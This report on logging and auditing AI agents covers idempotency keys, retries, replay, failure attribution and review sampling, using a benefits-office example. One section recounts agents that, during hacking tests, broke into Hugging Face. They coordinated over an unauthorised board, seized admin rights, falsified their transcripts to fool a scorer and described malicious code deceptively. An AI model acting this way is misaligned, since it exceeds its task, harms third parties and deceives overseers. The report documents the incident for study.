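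A second proposition shows that keys are sufficient. The service must act on each key at most once, return the original result for repeats, and resume where it left off if it stopped partway through a batch. The agent then repeats the request with the same key until it gets an answer. The action takes effect at most once because every copy of the request has the same key, including any still in flight or duplicated by the network. It takes effect at least once because the agent doesn't stop until the service confirms. The result depends on the service eventually answering and on the keys not expiring before then.

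### Keys compared with waiting

To test the effect of idempotency keys, Li changed the simulated services so that all eleven kinds of non-idempotent request accepted them. Only two kinds had accepted them before. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the faults tested. The agents attached keys in 98% of the faulty runs without help from the harness.

The few duplicates came from retries whose key didn't match the first attempt's. When the agent repeated an in-flight request with its original key, none of the 432 repeats caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of them led to duplicates. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both times the service carried out the action twice. A harness can prevent this by setting the key itself and not letting the model change it.

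If the service doesn't accept keys, the alternative is to wait. If the bank guarantees that every instruction takes effect within two minutes or not at all, the office can wait two minutes, plus any lag in the listing, before checking it. Li tested this with requests that always took effect after 90 seconds and with requests whose delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Policy | Exactly-once, 90-second delay | Average length of run | Exactly-once, variable delay | Average length of run |
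|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 minutes | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 minutes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 minutes | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted everywhere and attached by the harness | 93% | 1.5 minutes | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

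Waiting was slightly better than keys when the delay was short and known. When the delay varied, 16% of the runs still produced a duplicate with an hour's wait. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will miss requests that take longer. All the waiting times in the table would be too short for a bank that collects instructions during the day and carries them out overnight.

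Li also tested software meant to make retries safe without any change to the services. One version, based on a design by Mansoor and colleagues, checks whether an action has taken effect before repeating the request. It made almost no difference to the frontier models, which already did this, and raised the weakest model's exactly-once success only from 59% to 62%. An ideal harness that could see requests in flight reached only 87%, because it couldn't stop the network from delivering a request twice to a service without keys. When the harness attached a key to every request, success reached 99%.

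In another version, the model was told that the harness would check before any identical retry. This did harm in one case. GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help in 3% of the runs with a request in flight, down from 12%, and its rate of duplicate actions rose from 50% to 71%. The harness's check was no better than the model's own at detecting requests in flight.

Li divides the variation in duplicates among its possible causes. Where a query could show what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation that the analysis could explain. Where it couldn't, the services' rules on keys and queries accounted for 81%. The harness accounted for at most 3%. Li chose this analysis after planning the study, so its results are more tentative than the proofs, though consistent with them. For the benefits office, this means asking whether the bank accepts keys before paying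 for a better model.

### What the log needs for each attempt

With a separate entry for each attempt and a shared identifier for the intended payment, the log of the hardship grant could look like this:

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | Payment 58: 400 euros for this case | Payment 58: 400 euros for this case |
| Attempt | 58-1, sent at 11:41:05 | 58-2, sent at 11:42:05 |
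| Idempotency key | grant-58 | grant-58 |
| Reason for the attempt | Caseworker's approval | No answer within 60 seconds |
| Response | None | Bank confirms payment |
| Reconciled outcome, next morning | One debit of 400 euros on the bank statement | One debit of 400 euros on the bank statement |

If the keys were different, the office would have asked the bank for two payments, whatever its staff intended. Repeating an instruction is much safer after the bank has answered "too busy, try later" than after it has given no answer. When Li's harness repeated only requests that the service had clearly turned away this way, the results were as good as with no automatic retries.

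The payment component can't supply the final row, because the bank's confirmation of the second attempt doesn't show whether the first also went through. Someone has to compare the office's intended payments with the bank's statement and record the result. This step, called reconciliation, is the only one that would catch an instruction the network had delivered twice, because the office's log would contain just one attempt.

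Sometimes the outcome will still be unknown during reconciliation. Zhu and colleagues keep "unknown" separate from success and failure in their recovery program, and they accept that some tasks may have to stay unresolved. If the office's log offers only "paid" and "failed", staff will have to guess, and later readers won't know that the entry was a guess.

### Retries hidden in a client library

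Software usually communicates with a bank through a client library, a ready-made package that handles connections and errors. Many of these libraries automatically repeat a failed request and return only the final result to the code that called them.

Li simulated a common default setting in which the library repeats a request up to three times after a timeout or server error. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% across four models. The models' habit of checking first did not help, because the library resent the request before the model saw anything.

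The hidden retries improved ordinary measures of performance. The average run took 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7 and needed 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7. The agents no longer took up any of the operator's time. The system with hidden retries also made twice as many duplicates, but a manager comparing the two systems on speed and cost would probably have chosen it.

The log can also make events look better than they were. Suppose the benefits office's payment component uses a library that retries automatically. At 11:41, the component calls the library to pay 400 euros. The library sends the instruction, waits, sends it again, and returns the bank's confirmation. The harness then writes one entry: "Sends the instruction to the bank; bank confirms." Every field in that entry could be accurate given the information available to the harness, and a hash chain would protect the entry, but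 the bank may have paid twice, for a total of 800 euros.

The office can prevent this by turning off automatic retries for payments, so that every repeat goes through the payment component and gets its own log entry. If it keeps them, it has to make sure the library sends the same key each time and reports each attempt. The office can test this by blocking the test bank's reply in a trial run. If the log showed one attempt when the test bank had received three, the office would find the problem before any household was involved.

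### Repeated attempts at a check

A harness also retries steps that have no effect outside the system, such as asking the model again when its answer is unreadable. These retries can't repeat an action like a payment. But if the harness asks for a new output whenever a check rejects one, each new attempt is another chance for a bad output to pass the check.

Suppose the office adds a second language model that checks whether the documents support the income figure in a proposed payment, and that it wrongly passes 2% of bad proposals. The harness allows ten attempts per application. If every attempt is bad and the errors are independent, the check rejects all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

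1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Out of 1,000 applications whose documents can't support a payment, about 20 would get through with one attempt each, and about 183 with ten attempts each. The supplier could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2%, because that is the rate per attempt, but the office pays out per application, where the error rate after ten attempts would be about 18%.

The actual figure could be higher or lower than 18%. If the check is a fixed rule and the model keeps submitting the same numbers, the result will be the same each time, so extra attempts add no risk. If the harness gives the model the reason for a rejection, the model may correct a mistake, which is a good reason to allow retries. It may also change only what triggered the rejection and leave the mistake in place.

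A log that keeps only the last attempt would show one proposal and one passed check. To judge how far to trust that pass, an investigator needs the rejected proposals, the reason for each rejection and the number of attempts allowed. The audit office could then compare a sample of proposals that passed on the first attempt with a sample that passed on the eighth. The office could also limit the model to two attempts and refer the case to a caseworker if both fail, which would reduce the chance of a wrong pass to about 4% on the same assumptions.

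In the case Nian and colleagues describe, a policy check blocked an email, the agent changed it, and a person approved the new version. The second email isn't a repeat of the first, because its content is different, and an idempotency key can't link the two. Li notes that the payment company Stripe, for example, rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. The changed email would get a new identifier and a new key, and nothing in the log would connect it with the blocked one.

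Nian and colleagues say that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as identifiable phases of a run. In this case, the log would need a reference from the approved email to the blocked one, both texts, and a record of whether the approver knew about the block. The benefits office would need the same kind of record. If the rule check rejects a payment because the payslip is too old, the agent might resubmit it with a bank statement instead. The rules may allow this. If they don't, the agent has worked around the rule, and the caseworker should have known this when she approved the payment.

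### Durable execution

A crash causes much the same uncertainty as a timeout. Suppose the harness's computer fails just after 11:41 and restarts ten minutes later. If the harness began the case again from the application form, the model might propose a different decision, and the caseworker would have to give approval again. Many systems avoid this through durable execution. They save the result of each completed step, and after a crash they continue from the first step that has no saved result. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on running agents across different kinds of machines, gives LangGraph and Dapr Workflow as examples.

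*Pollard* (2026) describes a strict form of replay, in which the software returns a step's stored result without performing the operation again if the step's identity and stored result both match. The designers can test this by replacing the outside operation with one that raises an alarm if called. A strict replay of the hardship grant up to the caseworker's approval would neither call the model nor contact the archive.

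*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of how to find faults in systems with several agents, lists the conditions for such a replay. The task, program code and settings must be unchanged, and the program must behave the same way given the same inputs. The system must have recorded every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. It must also check that each recorded result belongs to the request being replayed. The model itself doesn't have to be predictable, because the replay uses its stored answers. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) point out in *Tracking State Footprints* that without those answers, a restarted agent must either redo its predecessor's reasoning or use the partial changes left behind to guess how far its predecessor got.

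Durable execution can't prevent a step from being repeated if the step took effect before the system saved its result. After the restart, the harness finds the caseworker's approval but no result for the payment, which could mean that it never sent the instruction or that it crashed before the answer arrived. If it resumes at the first step without a saved result, it will send the payment even if it has already done so. *Nexus* also distinguishes recovering recorded progress from knowing whether an outside action can safely be repeated.

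The remedy is to save the key before sending the instruction. After a crash, the harness can send the instruction again with the same key, and the bank will pay only once. If the harness hasn't saved the key, it will create a new one when it restarts, and the bank will treat the repeated instruction as a new payment.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a system that holds each of an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox with its key and status. After a crash, actions that had not gone out stay pending. Cordon resends an action that had gone out only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. Without that evidence, it marks the action for an audit or a correction and keeps the available details of its destination, content and permission. This is slower than an automatic retry, but it gives the office an accurate list of payments to ask the bank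 about.

### Compensation

Some systems try to repair a mistake with a second action that reverses it, which is called compensation. The usual pattern for this, the saga, dates from a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A saga divides a long task into steps and pairs each with an action that undoes it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

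*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds retries and the reversal of completed steps to existing agent frameworks. The software logs the start and the completion or failure of every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the error seems temporary and otherwise looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log and reverses the completed steps. It finds the reversing action in the developer's settings or the tool's description, and if neither contains one, it asks a language model.

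Perera and colleagues tested this on a task to book flights for three people, in which the third booking always failed and the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed in all three. With a more advanced model, RAC also failed in all three. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that logging all of an agent's steps doesn't guarantee that the agent will undo them.

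If RAC can't find a reversing action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Its designers acknowledge that this is a simplification. It would be dangerous for the benefits office, because the tools without a reversing action are often those whose effects are hardest to undo. For example, RAC would treat a letter telling the household that its grant had been approved as if it had changed nothing.

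Compensation also doesn't fully undo a duplicate action. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. If the office pays a household 800 euros on Tuesday and asks for 400 back two weeks later, the household may already have spent the money, and the extra income may have affected another benefit. The log has to keep both the second payment and the repayment. If it kept only the balance, a reader would see one grant of 400 euros and no sign of the error.

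The correction can go wrong too. Zhu and colleagues describe compensation as a separate operation that needs its own permission and can end with an unknown outcome. Suppose the office tries to recover the extra 400 euros by direct debit, and the request times out. If the office retries without checking whether the first debit went through, it could take 800 euros from the household and leave it with no grant. The recovery therefore needs its own key, attempt numbers and reconciled outcome, as the payment does.

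### Holding back actions that nobody can undo

Databases avoid partial results by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes something similar for agents, in which later steps can use only changes that have passed validation. This is harder when the changes are outside the system, because the benefits office can't discard a payment at someone else's bank the way a database discards its own unfinished changes.

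*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds back irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, until the rest of the task is complete and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Meanwhile, the agent receives a notice that the action is queued. A log for such a system has to distinguish "queued" from "sent", or an investigator might mistake the agent's request for a completed payment.

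The researchers tested this with tasks that prepared an outgoing message and then failed, so the message should never have been sent. They ran 500 such trials for each method.

| Method | Messages that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Compensation | 80% |
| Replay from saved checkpoints | 40% |
| Atomix | 0% |
| Atomix with the message wrongly classified | 60% |

Compensation failed because nobody can unsend a message. Replay failed because the system resent the message when it retried after a tool broke down or timed out. Two older methods also let nothing through, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on a developer's judgement about each tool. If someone at the benefits office marked payments as reversible because the bank has a recall form, Atomix would send the payments immediately.

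Holding actions back is a good way to stop an agent from paying before the office finishes its checks. It doesn't remove the uncertainty at 11:41, because the payment must still be sent eventually and its confirmation can still get lost. Mohammadi and colleagues use keys to prevent duplicates within a single running program, but they explicitly do not claim exactly-once behaviour through every crash.

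They also can't guarantee that actions through two outside services either both succeed or both fail. If the office releases a payment and a letter to the household together, the payment may succeed and the letter may fail. Atomix records which action went out and which didn't. The office then has to send the letter without paying the 400 euros again.

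## Reconstructing a decision from its log

Suppose the benefits office's log contains everything the audit office could ask for, and independent records confirm every entry. In July, the office refuses another household's application for the hardship grant. The household earns 1,840 euros net a month, which is below the income limit of 2,000, so the refusal is wrong, and an investigator opens the log.

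| Time | Component | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | Intake | Opens a case for a grant of 400 euros |
| 14:21 | Document retrieval | Returns a payslip (gross pay 2,310 euros, net pay 1,840 euros) and a bank statement (wages of 1,840 euros, transfer of 300 euros marked "loan from sister"); finds no earlier grants |
| 14:21 | Model | Proposes refusal; reasoning: "The payslip shows 2,310 euros, which is above the limit" |
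| 14:22 | Harness | Sends the refusal letter |

She wants to know what happened, which component was at fault, and why the model proposed a refusal. She can tell from the log what happened. The model never requested a payment, so the rule check never ran, and no caseworker saw the case before the letter went out.

The log also helps her find the component at fault. Document retrieval returned the right papers, and the logged text has the correct amounts with the correct labels. The harness gave the model all of it and sent the letter that matched the model's proposal. That leaves the model and the office's written instructions for it. If the instructions mention an income limit but don't define income, she still has to judge whether the model should have handled the ambiguity or the office should have defined the term.

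The reason for the model's output is harder to find. The log contains everything the model read and wrote, but it doesn't show which of those facts determined the output. Recording the model's internal calculations would add billions of numbers without explaining the output, and Nian and colleagues don't require an audit log to include them. The log includes a sentence of reasoning about gross pay, but the investigator can't assume that it explains the refusal.

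### Locating the fault in a long log

When several agents exchange messages while working on a task, it can be hard to identify the component at fault, even from a complete log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures this difficulty with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, a language model has to name the agent responsible and the step where it made the mistake.

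The benchmark defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Z*(*τ*) is 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. A new run, *τ*′, is identical to *τ* before step *t*, where a correct action replaces the one agent *i* took, and the later steps follow from the correction. The original action was a decisive error if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0. If a run has several decisive errors, the benchmark counts the earliest.

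The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the logs of Magentic-One, a hand-built system, no method found the right step in more than 8.77% of cases. These figures are dated. The agents used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the strongest models used to diagnose them included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since overtaken.

People found the task hard too. The three experts who labelled the failures spent about 84 hours on them, or 27 minutes per failure. They spent some of that time revisiting websites to check whether an agent had missed information or the site had never contained it. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

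*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the low scores to the benchmark's assumption that each failure has a single correct cause. The refused grant shows why this is plausible. Suppose the office has a guidance note saying that loans don't count as income, but document retrieval failed to fetch it and the model then counted the sister's loan. Correcting either mistake would have led to a grant. Under Who&When's rules, the correct answer would be document retrieval because its mistake came first, but a manager who thinks any competent assessor knows what a loan is would blame the model. The paper recommends collecting several diagnoses from different models. This gives the investigator more possible causes to examine, but she still has to choose what to fix. A test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass.

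A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids relying on experts' judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. The labels are much more reliable, but a failure with one inserted error may be easier to diagnose than one caused by vague instructions combined with a misleading bank statement.

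Readers in the study by Dai and colleagues scored as high as 91%, but they had an easier task. They had to name the fault in the code that the agent was trying to repair, and they could see the failing test's output and the agent's final changes. Finding the step where the agent itself went wrong is closer to what the investigator needs.

### Replay and re-running

The investigator can reproduce the case in two ways. In a replay, the harness runs again with the model's stored answer, as some systems do to recover from a crash. In a re-run, the harness sends the stored input to the model and gets a new answer.

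A replay shows how the rest of the system handled the model's answer. If it ends in the same refusal letter, the program code and settings account for everything after the model's proposal. The office can also use replays to test a repair. For example, it could add a checkpoint that sends every proposed refusal to a caseworker, replay last year's cases, and count how many letters the checkpoint would have held back. This works because the checkpoint comes after the model's answer. If the office changed the model's instructions instead, it could not reuse the stored answers, because the model wrote them in response to different text.

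A replay takes the model's proposed refusal as an input, so it cannot show why the model proposed it. To find out why, the investigator has to re-run the model, and the new answer may differ from the old one.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. In practice, the same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score.

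Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits of precision, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. But if the computer adds the two fours first, 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines found that the results vary mainly because a server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch affects how it splits up the sums. The benefits office's result can therefore depend on how busy the model company's server was at 14:21. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two have almost the same score, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces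 exactly the same results, so the main cause isn't the common explanation that processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines prompted a large open model with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, for Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

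When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. An organisation that runs its own model can make this change, but the benefits office uses a model on someone else's servers and depends on what the model company offers.

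If the investigator re-runs the refused case once, a proposed grant doesn't show that the log is false, and a proposed refusal doesn't show that refusal was inevitable. She needs to re-run the case many times and count the refusals. If 88 of 100 runs end in refusal, the office has a problem that probably affects other households. If only two do, this household was unlucky, but the office still has to decide whether it can accept a system that refuses eligible households at that rate.

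### When the provider retires the model

Re-running the model requires the same version. Once the provider has withdrawn it, the investigator can still read the stored answer and replay the rest of the run, but she can't get new answers from that version. A test on its successor would only show how the successor treats the case. If the successor approves the grant every time, that gives the office some reassurance about future applications but doesn't explain the refusal in July.

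The office can reduce this problem by doing the re-runs as soon as someone complains and storing the results with the case. It could also use a model it can download, and keep a copy. It would then need to keep the software and a record of the hardware too, because either can change how the model's calculations are rounded.

### Changing one thing at a time

Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error also suggests a test. The investigator changes only one part of the run, repeats it many times, and compares the number of refusals. She has to do this in a test copy of the system that can't send letters or payments. Tools she hasn't changed can return their stored results, but the test copy needs a working archive to answer new requests, such as a search the model didn't make in July.

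Invented results for the refused grant might look like this:

| Change | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Gross pay deleted from the payslip | 85 |
| Sister's loan deleted from the bank statement | 4 |
| Supermarket purchase deleted from the bank statement | 87 |
| Instructions say that loans are not income | 3 |

The loan made the difference. The gap between 88 and 85 is small enough to be chance, so gross pay probably had little effect, even though it is the only factor in the recorded reasoning. Deleting the supermarket purchase is a control, which shows that the refusals don't fall just because the bank statement is one line shorter.

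The investigator can test whole components in the same way. She could replace the output of document retrieval with a version typed by hand, or restore an earlier version of the instructions. If two changes each prevent the refusal, she can choose the one the office can make, such as adding a sentence to the instructions rather than asking households to hide their loans.

The test can miss a cause when either of two causes is enough on its own. If the gross pay alone or the loan alone would make the model refuse, deleting just one of them changes nothing, and she might wrongly rule out both unless she also deletes them together. Ten suspicious facts make 45 pairs, or 4,500 runs at 100 runs per pair, so she needs a good idea of which pairs to test.

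Even a clear result shows only what the answer depended on in this case, with this version of the model. It doesn't explain why the model treats a loan as income. That explanation hardly matters for the household's appeal, since the office knows enough to correct the decision and look for others like it.

### Recorded reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a harness can store this text in a field called "reason". The entry may accurately record what the model wrote without reflecting what determined the answer, as in the invented results above. A caseworker who relied on that field would tell the household that the office had confused gross and net pay. The office might then rewrite its instructions about payslips and keep refusing people who had borrowed money from relatives.

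The models that read logs for Dai and colleagues also overstated how well the evidence supported their answers. The researchers predicted that on a new set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 would overstate the share of its citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by at least 10 percentage points. It overstated that share by 30 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so by 47. In the original runs, the quoted passage did not appear anywhere in the material for 4% of Claude's citations, 7% of Gemini's and 15% of DeepSeek's. These results are a good reason to check a model's account of its own grounds before accepting it, though they don't test whether the model's reasoning led to its answer.

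Recorded reasoning is still worth keeping because it gives the investigator something to test. She might never have thought of gross pay without it. The office should label the field "reasoning text written by the model" and record whether the text is the original or a summary. If the law requires the office to give the household reasons, someone has to check that this text supplies them.

### Recovery without logs

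Sometimes the log is missing and only the finished text survives. An agent's output may have been copied into a report or an email that doesn't record where each passage came from. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing that can recover part of this information. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can slide a window along the text, score each stretch against every agent's pattern, and mark the points where the best match changes.

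In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95.

The results were much weaker in a test that removed all the agents' names. The method scored 21.51 to 24.45% at the level of whole agents, while the other methods scored 0 to 4.17%. It is hard to say how useful this is, because picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17 to 25% of the time. The other methods' low scores suggest that the measure requires more than picking the right agent, but a method that succeeds less than a quarter of the time still provides only weak evidence against any particular agent.

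The method also works only if the developers built in the patterns beforehand and the auditor has the keys. It recovers which agent wrote each passage and in what order, but not which tools the agents called or how they communicated. Nian and colleagues say it can't repair an altered record or check whether an agent followed a policy. If the benefits office had only the refusal letter, the method might show that the model had written it, but not whether the model had received the bank statement.

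### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises called ExploitGym when many of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

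The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the messages? | Board entries matched with transcripts | Settled for nearly all of a sample of 100 |
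| When did each agent act? | Times that agents happened to see during their runs | Approximate |
| Why did many agents stop at about 01:30 on 12 July? | The agents stopped together | Unknown; METR suspects an outside process |
| Why did agents join the attack? | Their written reasoning, sorted by a language model | Inferred |
| How did this behaviour arise in training? | None examined | Outside the investigation |

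The investigators used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. They chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and believed they had found the agent behind another six. From this and the gaps in the transcripts, METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

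An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had failed the same kind of test. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts found by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The investigators learned only during this last stage that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An auditor who accepts an organisation's selection of relevant logs could miss a finding like this.

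At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a falsified tool call. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones, and its automated search missed at least one falsification that the investigators knew about. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that stored the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any important way but can't rule it out.

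The transcripts were too long for the investigators to go through in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

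This matters most for the question of motive. METR concludes that the agents seemed to want information about the scorer, the program that would grade their exercises, more than they wanted the answers. In its analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, GPT-5.6 Sol could assign each agent several motives. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. Those figures barely distinguish the two explanations, so METR's conclusion depends more on a second classification by main motive, which gave about 60% for the scorer and 30% for solutions or transcripts. METR says the two motives are often ambiguous and that it had no time to inspect the classifications carefully.

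The written reasoning explained some things that a log of actions could not. Many agents worked hard to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. OpenAI ran no such check, so this effort would have been hard to explain without the reasoning. The reasoning also shows that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent probably knew it was exceeding its task, but it is less certain that its peers' behaviour made it continue.

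One way to find out would be to rerun an agent with different inputs, for example without messages from other agents. The investigators couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The benefits office has the same problem when a provider retires a model, though the model in this investigation had been out of use for only weeks.

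An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in certain cases. METR could not examine this because the agreed scope excluded causes in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need training records, because an incident log begins only after training ends.

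## Why a log is not oversight

Investigators read the Hugging Face transcripts because an attack had already happened. In an ordinary month, nobody has a similar reason to read the benefits office's log. Suppose the office decides 10,000 applications a month and gets 50 wrong. Even if each of those 50 decisions has a complete log entry that independent records confirm, the households will still have the wrong result.

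A log provides oversight only if someone reads it. The reader needs enough time, the competence to recognise an error, and the authority to stop or reverse a decision. Errors must also have consequences, or the office will probably repeat them. Passi and Singh (2026) give a similar list in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They say overseers need to know the system, see what it does, control it and have the chance to intervene in time. The agents' builders put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

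Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, criticise the belief that seeing inside a system is enough to hold it to account. They describe ten limits of transparency. For example, disclosure achieves little if those who see a problem have no power over the organisation responsible, and an organisation can hide an important fact by releasing it among thousands of unimportant ones. They recommend studying how people, rules and institutions work together with the software. For the benefits office, that means asking who opens the log and what that person can do about any problems they find.

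### A reader

The office could read a random 1% of its decisions. Each wrong decision then has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so all 50 stay out with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The sample contains at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, each wrong decision has a 0.5% chance of discovery, and the chance of discovering at least one of 50 falls to 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

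| Share reviewed | Decisions read | Wrong decisions in the sample, on average | Chance of at least one in the sample | Chance of recognising at least one, if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 5% | 500 | 2.5 | 92% | 72% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The 92% is only the chance that reviewers see at least one wrong decision. On average, the reviewers of a 5% sample never see 47 or 48 of the 50. The office can learn from sampling that it has a problem, but most of the affected households benefit only if it then searches for similar cases. With a 1% sample and reviewers who recognise half of the errors they see, the office would find about three of the year's 600 wrong decisions. It would also have a 5% chance of finding none, in which case it could report a full year of clean reviews.

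A better-chosen sample helps more than a slightly larger one. Suppose 45 of the 50 errors are among 2,000 refusals, which never pass through the rule check. If the office reads 100 refusals, the sample has a 90% chance of including a wrong one and takes the same work as the 1% sample. But the office has to suspect refusals first, and a manager who worries mainly about overpayments may sample only payments.

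### Enough time

Passi and Singh describe a test in which the five agents of Magentic-One had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer fits on one line, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

If a careful review of a grant decision also takes half an hour, the 1% sample takes 50 hours a month and the 5% sample takes 250. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions this carefully would take 5,000 hours, the work of more than 30 full-time staff. The caseworker in the hardship grant run had the case open for 77 seconds. At that speed, someone could click through all 10,000 decisions in 214 hours, less time than it takes to review the 5% sample carefully. An office that has a person look at every decision may therefore get less scrutiny than one that reviews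 a small sample properly.

The problem gets worse with more agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework from the Australian government, legible logs of every agent's actions don't solve this, because the deliberation behind a decision is spread over several agents and no single log contains all of it. A reviewer has to reconstruct that deliberation from several logs before she can judge the decision.

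### The competence to recognise an error

At the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result was within the permitted margin and the agent passed. Passi and Singh report that the scientists noticed the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. They needed the record, but they also had to know how a biologist would do the calculation.

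Experiments on human review suggest that seeing a machine's answer can make people worse at noticing that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Mammograms differ from benefits cases, and the experiment included far more errors than a working system should make. Still, the assumption that reviewers recognise half of the errors may be too optimistic. If they recognised only 20%, the office's 1% sample would have less than a one in ten chance of revealing anything.

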